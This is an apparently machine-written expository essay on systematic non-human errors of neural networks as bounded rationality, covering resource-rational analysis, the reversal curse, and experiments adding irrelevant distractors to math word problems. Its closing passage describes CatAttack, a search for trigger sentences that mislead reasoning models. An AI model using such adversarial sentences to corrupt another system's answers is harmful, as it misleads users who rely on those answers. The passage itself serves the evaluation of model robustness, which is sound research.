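# Systematic non-human errors of neural networks as a distinct form of bounded rationality

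## Bounded rationality and what makes an error non-human

Decision-making is boundedly rational when it is as good as an agent's limited information, time and computation allow, or when those limits explain it. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe people and organisations. Psychologists have since used it to explain many systematic human errors as by-products of sensible shortcuts.

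Neural networks, the learning systems behind today's language models and image classifiers, also have limits and err systematically. Some of their errors look familiar, but others look odd. A language model may learn that A is B but fail to infer that B is A, get an arithmetic problem wrong because it includes an irrelevant sentence, or miscount the letters in a word. Tiny engineered changes to an input can alter a network's answer, and a network can fail at an unfamiliar version of a familiar task. Whether such errors amount to a different kind of bounded rationality from the human one depends on what bounded rationality requires and on what makes an error non-human. If they do, a single scale that ranks people and AI systems by how rational they are may mislead.

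### Limited agents and their environments

Simon criticized the idea of perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability given what the agent knows. This definition leaves out the work of finding that action. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes an agent that cannot list every option or foresee every consequence. The agent sets an acceptable level of outcome and stops searching at the first option that reaches it, which Simon later called satisficing. Someone selling a house this way sets a minimum price and takes the first offer that meets it, without working out the best offer they might get.

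*Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) added the agent's surroundings to Simon's account of bounded rationality. Simon imagined a simple organism that looks for food, sees only a short way ahead and can store enough energy for a limited number of moves. Its survival depends on how plentiful food is as well as on how far it can see. Wandering at random and turning towards any food that comes into view works where food is plentiful but kills the organism where food is scarce, so judging a shortcut requires looking at the environment as well as the agent.

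Writing in 1995, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credited Simon's work with describing real agents but found in it no general account of how a limited agent ought to be designed. Their own proposal, bounded optimality, starts from the machine and asks which program it should run:

$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of programs it can run, and *l* is one of those programs. *E* is the set of environments the agent may face, each with its probability. *V* is the expected utility when *M* runs *l*, averaged over those environments, and "argmax" selects the program with the highest *V*. Chess shows how bounded optimality differs from perfect rationality. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the best moves but lose on time. For any given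 computer under tournament rules, some program has the best expected score. That program is bounded-optimal, even though it will sometimes play a bad move.

Suppose a machine can run any one of three decision procedures. Each has a quality *q*, the expected reward of the choice it produces, and a running time *t* in seconds. Each second of delay subtracts *c* from the reward. Russell and Subramanian prove that when *c* is fixed, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of *q* − *ct*.

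| Procedure | *q* | *t* | *q* − *ct* at *c* = 0.01 | at *c* = 0.05 | at *c* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick glance | 0.50 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | **0.35** |
| Careful check | 0.80 | 4 | 0.76 | **0.60** | 0.20 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.90 | 10 | **0.80** | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Exhaustive search is the best strategy when delay matters little, but a quick glance is best when delay matters a lot, even though it produces the worst choices of the three strategies. An observer who looked only at the quality of those choices would call the agent irrational.

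Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made this kind of calculation into a method for psychology in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). In simplified form, they look for the mental strategy

$$h^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{h} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(h)] - \mathbb{E}[cost(h)] \right)$$

where *h* ranges over the strategies that a brain can carry out, *u*(*h*) is the utility of the result, *cost*(*h*) is the time and effort that the strategy uses up, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value. In the table, *q* plays the part of expected utility and *ct* that of cost. The researcher specifies the problem that a mind has to solve and the operations available to it, derives the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two disagree, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Lieder and Griffiths, with others, treated anchoring in this way. Anchoring is the tendency of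 people's estimates to stay too close to a number that they happened to consider first. If people adjust an estimate in steps and each step takes time, then stopping early, with some bias left over, can be the best policy.

Bounded optimality is a property of a program on a machine, while resource-rational analysis is a way of explaining behaviour. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer founded a related school that studies ecological rationality, which is how well a simple rule fits the environment in which an agent uses it. A rule that ignores most of the available information can do better than one that uses all of it, such as when data are scarce and noisy. Some mistakes are still irrational under each of these accounts. For example, an agent is not boundedly optimal if its machine could have run a better program, however tight its limits are.

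### How a language model works

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or groups of digits, and replaces each token with a number. The word "strawberry" may therefore reach the model as two or three numbers rather than ten letters.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so that the right token becomes a little more probable. To produce an answer, the system uses the predicted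 probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually also fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights through further training, for instance on examples of good answers.

A model can take a fact from its weights or from the prompt, the text that the user supplies. Training spreads a fact across many weights, usually with no record of its source. Information in the prompt (in-context information) affects the answer without changing the weights, and it doesn't affect a later conversation unless someone supplies it again. The closest human comparison, though a loose one, is between what a person remembers and what is written on the page in front of them. Experimenters have to specify whether they are testing facts in the weights or in the prompt, because a model may fail with a fact in its weights but succeed with the same fact in its prompt.

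The amount of computation matters too. A standard model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. A chain of thought loosens this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, with each step becoming part of the input for the next. Reasoning models receive extra training to do this, typically through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers can also control how many tokens such a model uses before it answers. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, allowing more tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions with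 the same weights. A wrong answer produced with few tokens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Defining a non-human error

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) credits the formal notion of a non-human error to *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning* (Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar, 2022). *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) later tied the notion to measurements of people. It calls a machine's error "human-like" if people would tend to make it too, and "non-human-like" if they would be unlikely to. The distinction applies only if people are consistent about what they get right and wrong, because if human errors fell at random, there would be no set of human errors to compare with the machine's.

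The condition is hard to meet in practice. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues asked two face-recognition systems whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. At least one system erred on 363 pairs. The researchers then showed people those pairs, along with 180 that both systems had judged correctly, and analysed three human answers for each pair. They measured agreement between people on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was moderate on the pairs that both systems had judged correctly (0.51) and no better than chance on the pairs where a system had erred (−0.05). The errors that have to be classified as human-like or non-human-like are all in this second group, and three answers would be weak evidence for classifying any one of them.

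Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use a simpler rule. They trained a classifier to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog, and they count confusing two dog breeds as a human-like error and confusing a cat with a dog as a non-human one. By that rule, 1,843 of the classifier's 4,280 errors were non-human. For skin lesions, they count any confusion of a malignant growth with a benign one as non-human, though they concede that people make some of these errors too. The rule is practical for the safety filter they built, but it measures how serious an error is, and people also make serious errors.

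A comparative definition avoids this problem. A non-human error is a systematic error that people do not make, or make in a clearly different pattern, when given the same task under comparable conditions. A human counterpart is an error people make that resembles the machine's error in trigger, pattern and, ideally, cause.

The pattern of errors matters because two solvers can fail equally often but on different items. Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. They may miss the same ten questions or have no misses in common. Even if their errors were unrelated, they would share one miss on average by chance (a tenth of a tenth of 100). Researchers therefore measure error consistency, the degree to which two solvers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone predict.

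Machine errors that look strange individually can still occur largely on cases that people find hard. In the face study, people wrongly matched fewer than 5% of the pairs that showed two different people, but failed to match about 30% of the pairs that showed one person twice. Similarly, 237 of the 363 pairs that the systems got wrong showed one person twice. People also did worse on the pairs that a system had got wrong.

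### Performance and competence

Even a well-documented failure may reveal little about what a system can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface. Firestone takes this as a sign that they have some grasp of gravity and may drop things only because they control their hands poorly.

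Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might have been the reason. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some vocabulary but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly: impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He illustrates the third with work on cropped photographs. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of an image, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Neural networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they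 had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same. The task is trivial for people, but all nine networks stayed at or near chance. Firestone could find no unfair constraint that would explain this gap either.

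Language models raise the same problem. Millière and Rathkopf define competence without reference to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers often use the distinction between competence and performance to discount a model's success, but seldom to discount its failure. One of their examples is sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant subject. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled these sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test items. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

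The distinction is open to abuse, since a determined defender can blame any failure on some obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf partly address this by excusing a failure only if the obstacle actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. People can still disagree about what belongs to an ability, and therefore about which obstacles count. Even if a failure is excused, the user has still received a wrong answer.

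### Three questions to ask of an error

Whether a particular error is non-human, and what it implies about rationality, comes down to three questions:

- Do people make the error when researchers test them under comparable conditions?
- Is the pattern of the error the same in people and in machines?
- Is the cause the same?

Determining whether people make an error requires data on people, because intuition is a poor substitute. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging non-human performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The answer also depends on which people take part. In the face study, white participants misjudged 45% of the pairs in which both faces were black, while black participants misjudged 4%.

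Even when people and machines share an error, its pattern can differ. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the evidence and separates errors that people typically avoid from errors that reproduce human biases. Some errors fit neither group neatly. For example, proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later updates, affects language models far more than it affects people. Such a difference of degree counts as a different pattern only if something else also changes, such as what triggers the error or how quickly it grows as information accumulates.

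The causes of errors are the hardest to establish. Language models show anchoring, as people do. Song and colleagues trace such biases to the human writing in the training data, the human ratings used in fine-tuning, and features of the model's design, such as a rule that lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. A model that learned anchoring from human writing would make a human error without the shortage of time that may explain the error in people, so the resource-rational explanation would not apply to it.

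An unfamiliar cause does not make a system incompetent, however. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a process unlike the human one cannot amount to real ability. Their counterexample is a network that adds correctly by a general method that no person uses. An unfamiliar cause also does not make an error non-human if people make the same error in the same pattern. The cause does matter to whether machines have a different kind of bounded rationality, because a theory of bounded rationality explains an error by the limit that produces it.

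## Training experiments with invented facts: the reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often cannot do this with a fact they learned in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They found that training a model on "A is B" does not make it better at answering questions that give B and ask for A. They used invented facts so that they could choose the order in which each fact appeared, since outsiders rarely know the order in which a real fact appears in a model's training text.

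### The invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions of people who do not exist, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In 30 of these facts the name always came first, and in another 30 the description did. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be turned round. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on this material and tested them with wordings that had not appeared in training. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

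| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the researchers required an exact match, which is harder for a description than for a name.

An accuracy of zero could hide partial learning, since the right name might have become more probable without becoming the top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs across four model sizes. Neither a larger dataset nor different training settings helped, and a model from another family, Llama-1, failed in the same way. The same effect appeared when Llama-1 models were trained on instructions. They scored above 80% on new questions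 when the instructions put the question before the answer, but below 7% when the answer came first.

The researchers also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each parent in these pairs, GPT-4 answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than that from the invented celebrities, for two reasons. The researchers kept only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, which exaggerates the gap, and developers may have trained GPT-4 to avoid identifying private individuals. Such training cannot fully explain the gap, because Llama-1 models that had not received it also named parents much more often than children.

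Newer models still fail the controlled test. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Qwen-3.5 4B on facts stated in one order. Across three datasets, the models' accuracy in the reverse order ranged from 0% to 16%. Qwen-3.5, which Jeon and colleagues included because it is designed for reasoning, correctly answered at least 99% of the parent–child questions in the trained order and at most 3% in the reverse order.

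### Why one direction leaves the other untouched

An autoregressive model predicts only forwards, so training on a sentence such as "Alice's husband is Bob" changes the weights to make Bob more probable given Alice, but does not train the model to predict Alice from Bob. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences in a single-layer transformer, which is simple enough to analyse exactly, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*.

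Their model receives two tokens, a person *s* and a relation *r*, and gives every possible answer *y* a score:

$$\text{score}(y \mid s, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}W_{y,s} + \tfrac{1}{2}W_{y,r}$$

*W* is a table of weights, in which the entry *W*<sub>y,s</sub> is the amount that *s* adds to the score of *y*. The model attends equally to both tokens, so each token's weight is multiplied by one half. The answer with the highest score is the most probable. Ma and colleagues represent "wife" as the exact negative of "husband", which builds the opposition between the two relations into the model from the start.

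Suppose that training covers two couples, Alice and Bob and Carol and Dan, and that every training sentence gives a wife and asks for her husband. Training must raise the entry that leads from Alice to Bob. To answer the reverse question, the model would also need the entry from Bob to Alice to be larger than the entry from Bob to Carol. Many different tables fit the training sentences, and some of them have this property. An earlier theorem identifies the kind of table that training approaches. Apart from overall scale, it is the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values, a measure of its size and complexity) that still keeps each right answer ahead of the wrong ones by a fixed margin. An entry from Bob to Alice would increase the norm without helping with any training sentence, so it stays at zero. For the two couples, the solution gives these scores, up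 to a constant factor:

| Question | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Alice's husband? | −0.25 | −0.25 | **0.75** | −0.25 |
| Who is Bob's wife? | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

On the forward question, one answer is clearly the most probable. On the reverse question, the model gives the wives a higher probability than the husbands, but Alice and Carol tie. It has learned that the answer is a wife, but not which one. Ma and colleagues prove that this tie occurs with any number of couples from two up. Berglund and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than another name from the set.

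Jeon and colleagues give a shorter argument for a model trained only on two-token sequences. If B never appears as an input during training, the weights that lead out of B don't affect the training error, so training never changes them. The probability of A given B therefore stays at its initial value, one divided by the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Ma and colleagues also found a way to fill in the missing entry without training on any reversed fact. They add statements that seem to be empty, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. A reduced version with one couple shows why this can work. Let *f* be the weight from Alice to Alice, *m* from Bob to Bob, *l* from Alice to Bob, and *g* from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm of this two-by-two table is

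$$\sqrt{f^2+g^2+l^2+m^2+2\,|fm-gl|}$$

With the forward fact alone, *l* is 1 while *f* and *m* are 0. The norm is 1 if *g* is 0 and 2 if *g* is 1, so training leaves the reverse link empty. Adding the identity statements raises *f* and *m* to 1. The norm is then about 2.24 if *g* is 0 and 2 if *g* is 1, so the simplest table includes the reverse link.

The method worked only partly in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from zero to about 50%, but only after they reworded the identity statements as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy was almost 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also learned an unwanted shortcut, naming Bob as the wife of Bob. The one-layer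 analysis explains why the reverse link is missing in a simple case, but it explains less about how a deep model stores names of several tokens.

### Word order or meaning

A model might fail to reverse a fact because it has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about synthetic families. The text gave relations in both directions for most families, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but in only one direction for the test families.

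Suppose a model has been trained on the sentence "A is the father of B." Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related, but keeps the order of the training sentence, with A in the question and B in the answer. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence but reverses the order. With suitable amounts of training, models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that needed the inverse relation but kept the order. They did far worse when the order changed. If the cause were missing knowledge of inverse relations, the question about the son should have been the harder one.

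Symmetric relations support the same conclusion. Reversing "A is a friend of B" requires no second relation word, yet models had about as much trouble reversing these facts as facts about fathers and sons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that order is the main cause, but their evidence comes from short template sentences and models trained from scratch. They examined one pretrained model but did not compare forward and reverse questions in it.

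### What the remedies change

The most direct remedy is to train the model on both orders. Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), trained models on text in its normal order and again in reverse, optionally keeping names intact. Zhu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, writing people's jobs both as "A's job is chef" and as "chef is the job of A". Accuracy in the two directions became almost identical. This closes the gap, but because the model was trained on both directions, it does not need to infer one from the other.

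Masked training changes the task instead of the text. The developer hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them, so "___ is the director of the film" gives practice in getting from the description to the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked which part of this practice matters. They compared a masked language model, which can use words on both sides of a gap, with an autoregressive model that sees a masked copy of a passage before predicting the full version. Most facts in the training data appeared in both orders, but the test facts appeared in only one. The researchers then repeated the training without ever masking the source, the entity that comes first in the fact and is the answer to the reverse question. Accuracy on reverse questions was as follows:

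| Dataset | Masked language model | Autoregressive model with masked copies | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was near zero. The first two columns do not compare the methods fairly for the nonsense entities and the celebrities, because the masked model there was BERT-Large (340 million weights) and the autoregressive model was Gemma-3 (four billion). In the last column, which is more informative, seeing the words on both sides of a gap did not help unless the model sometimes had to predict the source. The reworded identity bridge is compatible with this result, because "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes Alice a prediction target, although the prompt contains her name and not Bob's.

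Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether successful models stored a single fact that they could read in either direction. They examined the networks' internal activity, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, and found that the activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. They also subtracted one from the other and trained a simple classifier to tell the result from the difference between two separate facts. In the autoregressive model, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same entity. Both results suggest that the models store the two directions separately, though the classifier could detect only linear relationships and might have missed a more complicated link.

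Diffusion language models extend masked training by learning to generate text from a fully masked passage, filling it in over several steps and in any order. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, a diffusion model called LLaDA correctly answered 44% to 48% of reverse questions about parents and children, while the autoregressive models answered at most 16%.

Masking alone does not fully explain this advantage. Filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches a model to get from B to A when B stands to the right of the gap. In the reverse question, "B is ___", it stands to the left. Jeon and colleagues show how the lesson can carry over in a one-layer model. The contribution of B to the score of A is a product:

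$$\alpha \times Y_{A,B}$$

*Y*<sub>A,B</sub> is the stored link from B to A, and *α* is the attention from the gap to B. In many current models, a token's position affects the attention but not the stored link. Training on "___ is B" strengthens the link, and the model can use it to answer the reverse question as long as the gap still attends to B.

They tested this explanation by changing only how a small diffusion model encodes position. When position also altered the stored content, accuracy on reversed ten-token sequences was 11.5%. Rotary encoding, the usual method in current models, limits the effect of position to attention and raised accuracy to 43.1%. ALiBi, which disturbs attention even less, raised it to 99.8%. An autoregressive model of similar size scored zero. The explanation fits the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, because the links from A to B and from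 B to A are still separate weights. Masked training can set both weights from one sentence, whereas next-token training sets only one.

The remaining failures are large. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. It correctly answered 92% of questions in the trained form, but accuracy fell to 47% for "Who is B's child?" and 25% for "Whose parent is B?". Accuracy was about as low, at 24%, for "Whose child is A?", which still asks for B given A but words the question differently. On facts about companies and their chief executives, accuracy fell from 84% in the trained form to below 1% in reverse.

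Part of this gap may come from the training method. In the question stage, the researchers left the question visible and masked only the answer, which again gave practice in one direction. Their remedy, DiffER, masks whole names at once and adds a few hundred reversed facts and exercises on inverse relations. It raised reverse accuracy by about three percentage points at most. Order may be the main cause of the reversal curse in autoregressive models, but these results show that a model trained in both directions can still depend heavily on the wording of the question.

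### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The same models can reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact into GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the fact in reverse. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 97% in one direction.

The difference lies in how the model finds the answer. When the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" and then asks who directed it, the model can attend to the earlier mention of the film and copy the name beside it. This requires only a general procedure for using text, which the model could learn from the many documents that restate a fact in another order. When the prompt does not contain the fact, the model has to use the film's title to retrieve the name from its weights, and training has not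 stored a link from the film to the director.

Zhu and colleagues saw this general procedure emerge in their small models. Each prompt stated "A is the father of B", using names new to the model, and the model had to complete "B is the son of". Accuracy was near zero after training on 2,000 synthetic families but at least 95% after 10,000, provided the text was varied enough. They caution that with so few names in the prompt, a model may succeed by simple matching.

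In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally drew reversals and simple deductions more flexibly from material in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same material. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included such inferences, which a model had drawn from the training documents in its prompt. In *Latent Learning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure to learn information that the current task does not require but a later one might. Models used that information more flexibly when an idealised retrieval system put the relevant training documents back into the prompt.

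The reversal curse therefore shows that a model cannot retrieve some of its stored facts from a given starting point. It is poor evidence that the model cannot reason about inverse relations. Writing out a chain of thought helps only if one of the steps happens to produce the missing name, which the model can then check in the direction it was trained on.

### Whether people are free of it

Berglund and colleagues did not test people, but they point out that people also find some memories easier to use in one direction. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and in experiments with lists, backward recall is generally harder. Some psychologists argue that the two directions use different mechanisms, because changes to the visual and spatial layout of a list affected backward recall but not forward recall. Lists are an imperfect comparison, however, because reciting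 one backwards means reconstructing a whole sequence, while the celebrity questions ask for one member of a pair.

Experiments on word pairs are a closer comparison. In 1962 the psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed a principle of associative symmetry: learning to go from A to B creates an equally strong association from B to A. They attributed apparent differences between the directions to availability, meaning how easily a person can produce each item as an answer. Michael Kahana pointed out in 2002 that equal average scores would not prove the principle, since a person might remember some pairs only forwards and an equal number only backwards. To check for this, he tested the same pairs in both directions and found that success in one strongly predicted success in the other, as one would expect if people store a pair as a unit. The language models show almost no transfer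 between directions, and even the repaired ones appear to store a separate entry for each direction.

Availability also makes the celebrity result look less human. "Tom Cruise" is a much easier name to recall than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so someone who had learned both names well should find it at least as easy to name Pfeiffer's son as to name Cruise's mother, but GPT-4 did worse at naming the son.

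Other primates may offer a closer counterpart. In *Brain Mechanisms of Reversible Symbolic Reference* (2023), Van Kerkoerle and colleagues taught people and macaque monkeys to associate pairs of stimuli shown in a fixed order, then scanned their brains. The human brains showed a surprise response to pairs that broke the learned association, even when the stimuli came in reverse order. The monkeys' brains responded to violations only in the learned order. Spontaneous reversal may therefore be a special human ability, and one-way associations are not unique to artificial networks.

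The comparison with people is not yet fair. Someone who reads a sentence about Daphne Barrington has the name and the film in mind together and can rehearse them in either order. This is more like a model with the fact in its prompt than a model adjusting its weights to predict the next token. People may reverse the fact at that moment and store the result. A stricter test would teach people the invented celebrities in one order, prevent rehearsal and question them later. On present evidence, people also favor the learned direction, but less strongly, and researchers know of no human case in which learning a simple fact one way gives no help the other way. The models' complete failure therefore counts as a non-human error because its pattern differs, whether or not one-way storage turns out to be a rational use of a model's limits.

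### From invented facts to models in use

Experiments with invented facts show what happens when a model learns a fact in only one order, but not how often users will encounter the resulting errors. Large training sets repeat well-known facts in many forms and in both orders, which hides the curse. Berglund and colleagues expect it to persist for rarely mentioned facts, such as the names of celebrities' parents, which may appear in only one order. Researchers can't estimate how common such facts are from an experiment in which they wrote all the text.

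Fine-tuning on a few dozen facts also differs from the original training on a vast body of text. Other work partly addresses this difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found the same complete failure to reverse facts. Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion weights and estimated that a training document influenced an answer far more when it gave the fact in the same order as the question than when it gave it in reverse. The autoregressive models in the newer test by Jeon and colleagues have at most eight billion weights, so their results do not show how the largest current models behave.

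A deployed model may also have tools that were unavailable in the experiments. If it searches the web for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the page it finds enters the prompt, and the model can then reverse the fact. A correct answer therefore does not show whether its weights store the fact in both directions. The model may also answer wrongly because it never learned the fact in either direction.

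## Experiments that add irrelevant information to a problem

Language models can reliably infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in their prompt. But a model can still answer wrongly when its prompt contains everything it needs, if the prompt also contains irrelevant information. Experimenters study this by adding distractors, which are material that doesn't change the correct answer. They test a model on each problem with and without the distractor and measure how much its accuracy falls. Missing knowledge can't explain the fall, because both versions contain the same question and the same relevant facts.

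### A word problem with and without a distractor

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The researchers then add that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This doesn't affect Jessica's age, but a solver who assumes that every sentence matters may work the "three times" into the answer anyway. The added sentence is also odd, because Jessica was 4 at the time, which makes the father 12 then and only 14 when Claire was born.

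Shi and colleagues built their dataset, GSM-IC, from 100 fairly easy problems in GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. They added one irrelevant sentence at a time and varied its topic, the people it mentioned and the size of its number, which gave 58,052 problems. They tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5. The models solved all the altered versions for no more than 18% of the original problems that they could solve.

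That measure is strict. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of a problem's 40 versions, independently of the others, it will solve all 40 only about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). Average accuracy was much higher than 18%. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 80% for a GPT-3 variant on this dataset.

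The size of the added number made little difference, but the overlap in wording between the added sentence and the problem mattered. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the model that it could ignore irrelevant information, included a distractor in a worked example, or sampled several solutions and took the most common answer. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems, so the distractors made the right solution less likely but the models could still produce it.

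### Distractors that seem to matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They also made GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

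Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of all the leading models they tested, including the early reasoning model o1-preview, by up to 65%. Worked examples helped less than in the earlier experiment, even when they contained similar distractors or showed the same question. The researchers concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

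The result does not fully support this conclusion. Someone who takes the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out can reach 185 logically. School problems seldom include irrelevant details, so the error may lie in how the solver interprets the problem. Without scores from people on the same problems, it is hard to say how unusual this interpretation is.

Other critics think that the distractors in these datasets are too easy to spot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, argue that sentences made from fixed templates often stray from the story, and that a solver can learn to ignore them. They used GPT-3.5 to write distractors that fit better, such as the number of slices in a medium pizza in a problem about someone who buys only large and small ones. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023,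 solved 62.0% of the original problems, 55.8% of GSM-Symbolic and 40.2% of the new set.

Part of the larger fall may come from the distractors, which GPT-3.5 both wrote and checked, because some are not strictly irrelevant. In one example, a restaurant adds a service fee to bills above $26, and the bill comes to $25. The fee doesn't change the answer, but a careful solver has to work out the total before ruling it out.

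Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated each problem from a graph of its quantities and the links between them. This gave them more control, because they could add exact amounts of irrelevant material. The distractors made models choose the wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

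### Reasoning models and newer systems

Writing out a chain of thought can help a model disregard irrelevant details, but such details still cause errors. In the CatAttack study (2025), Rajeev and colleagues used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. They then tried the successful sentences on reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

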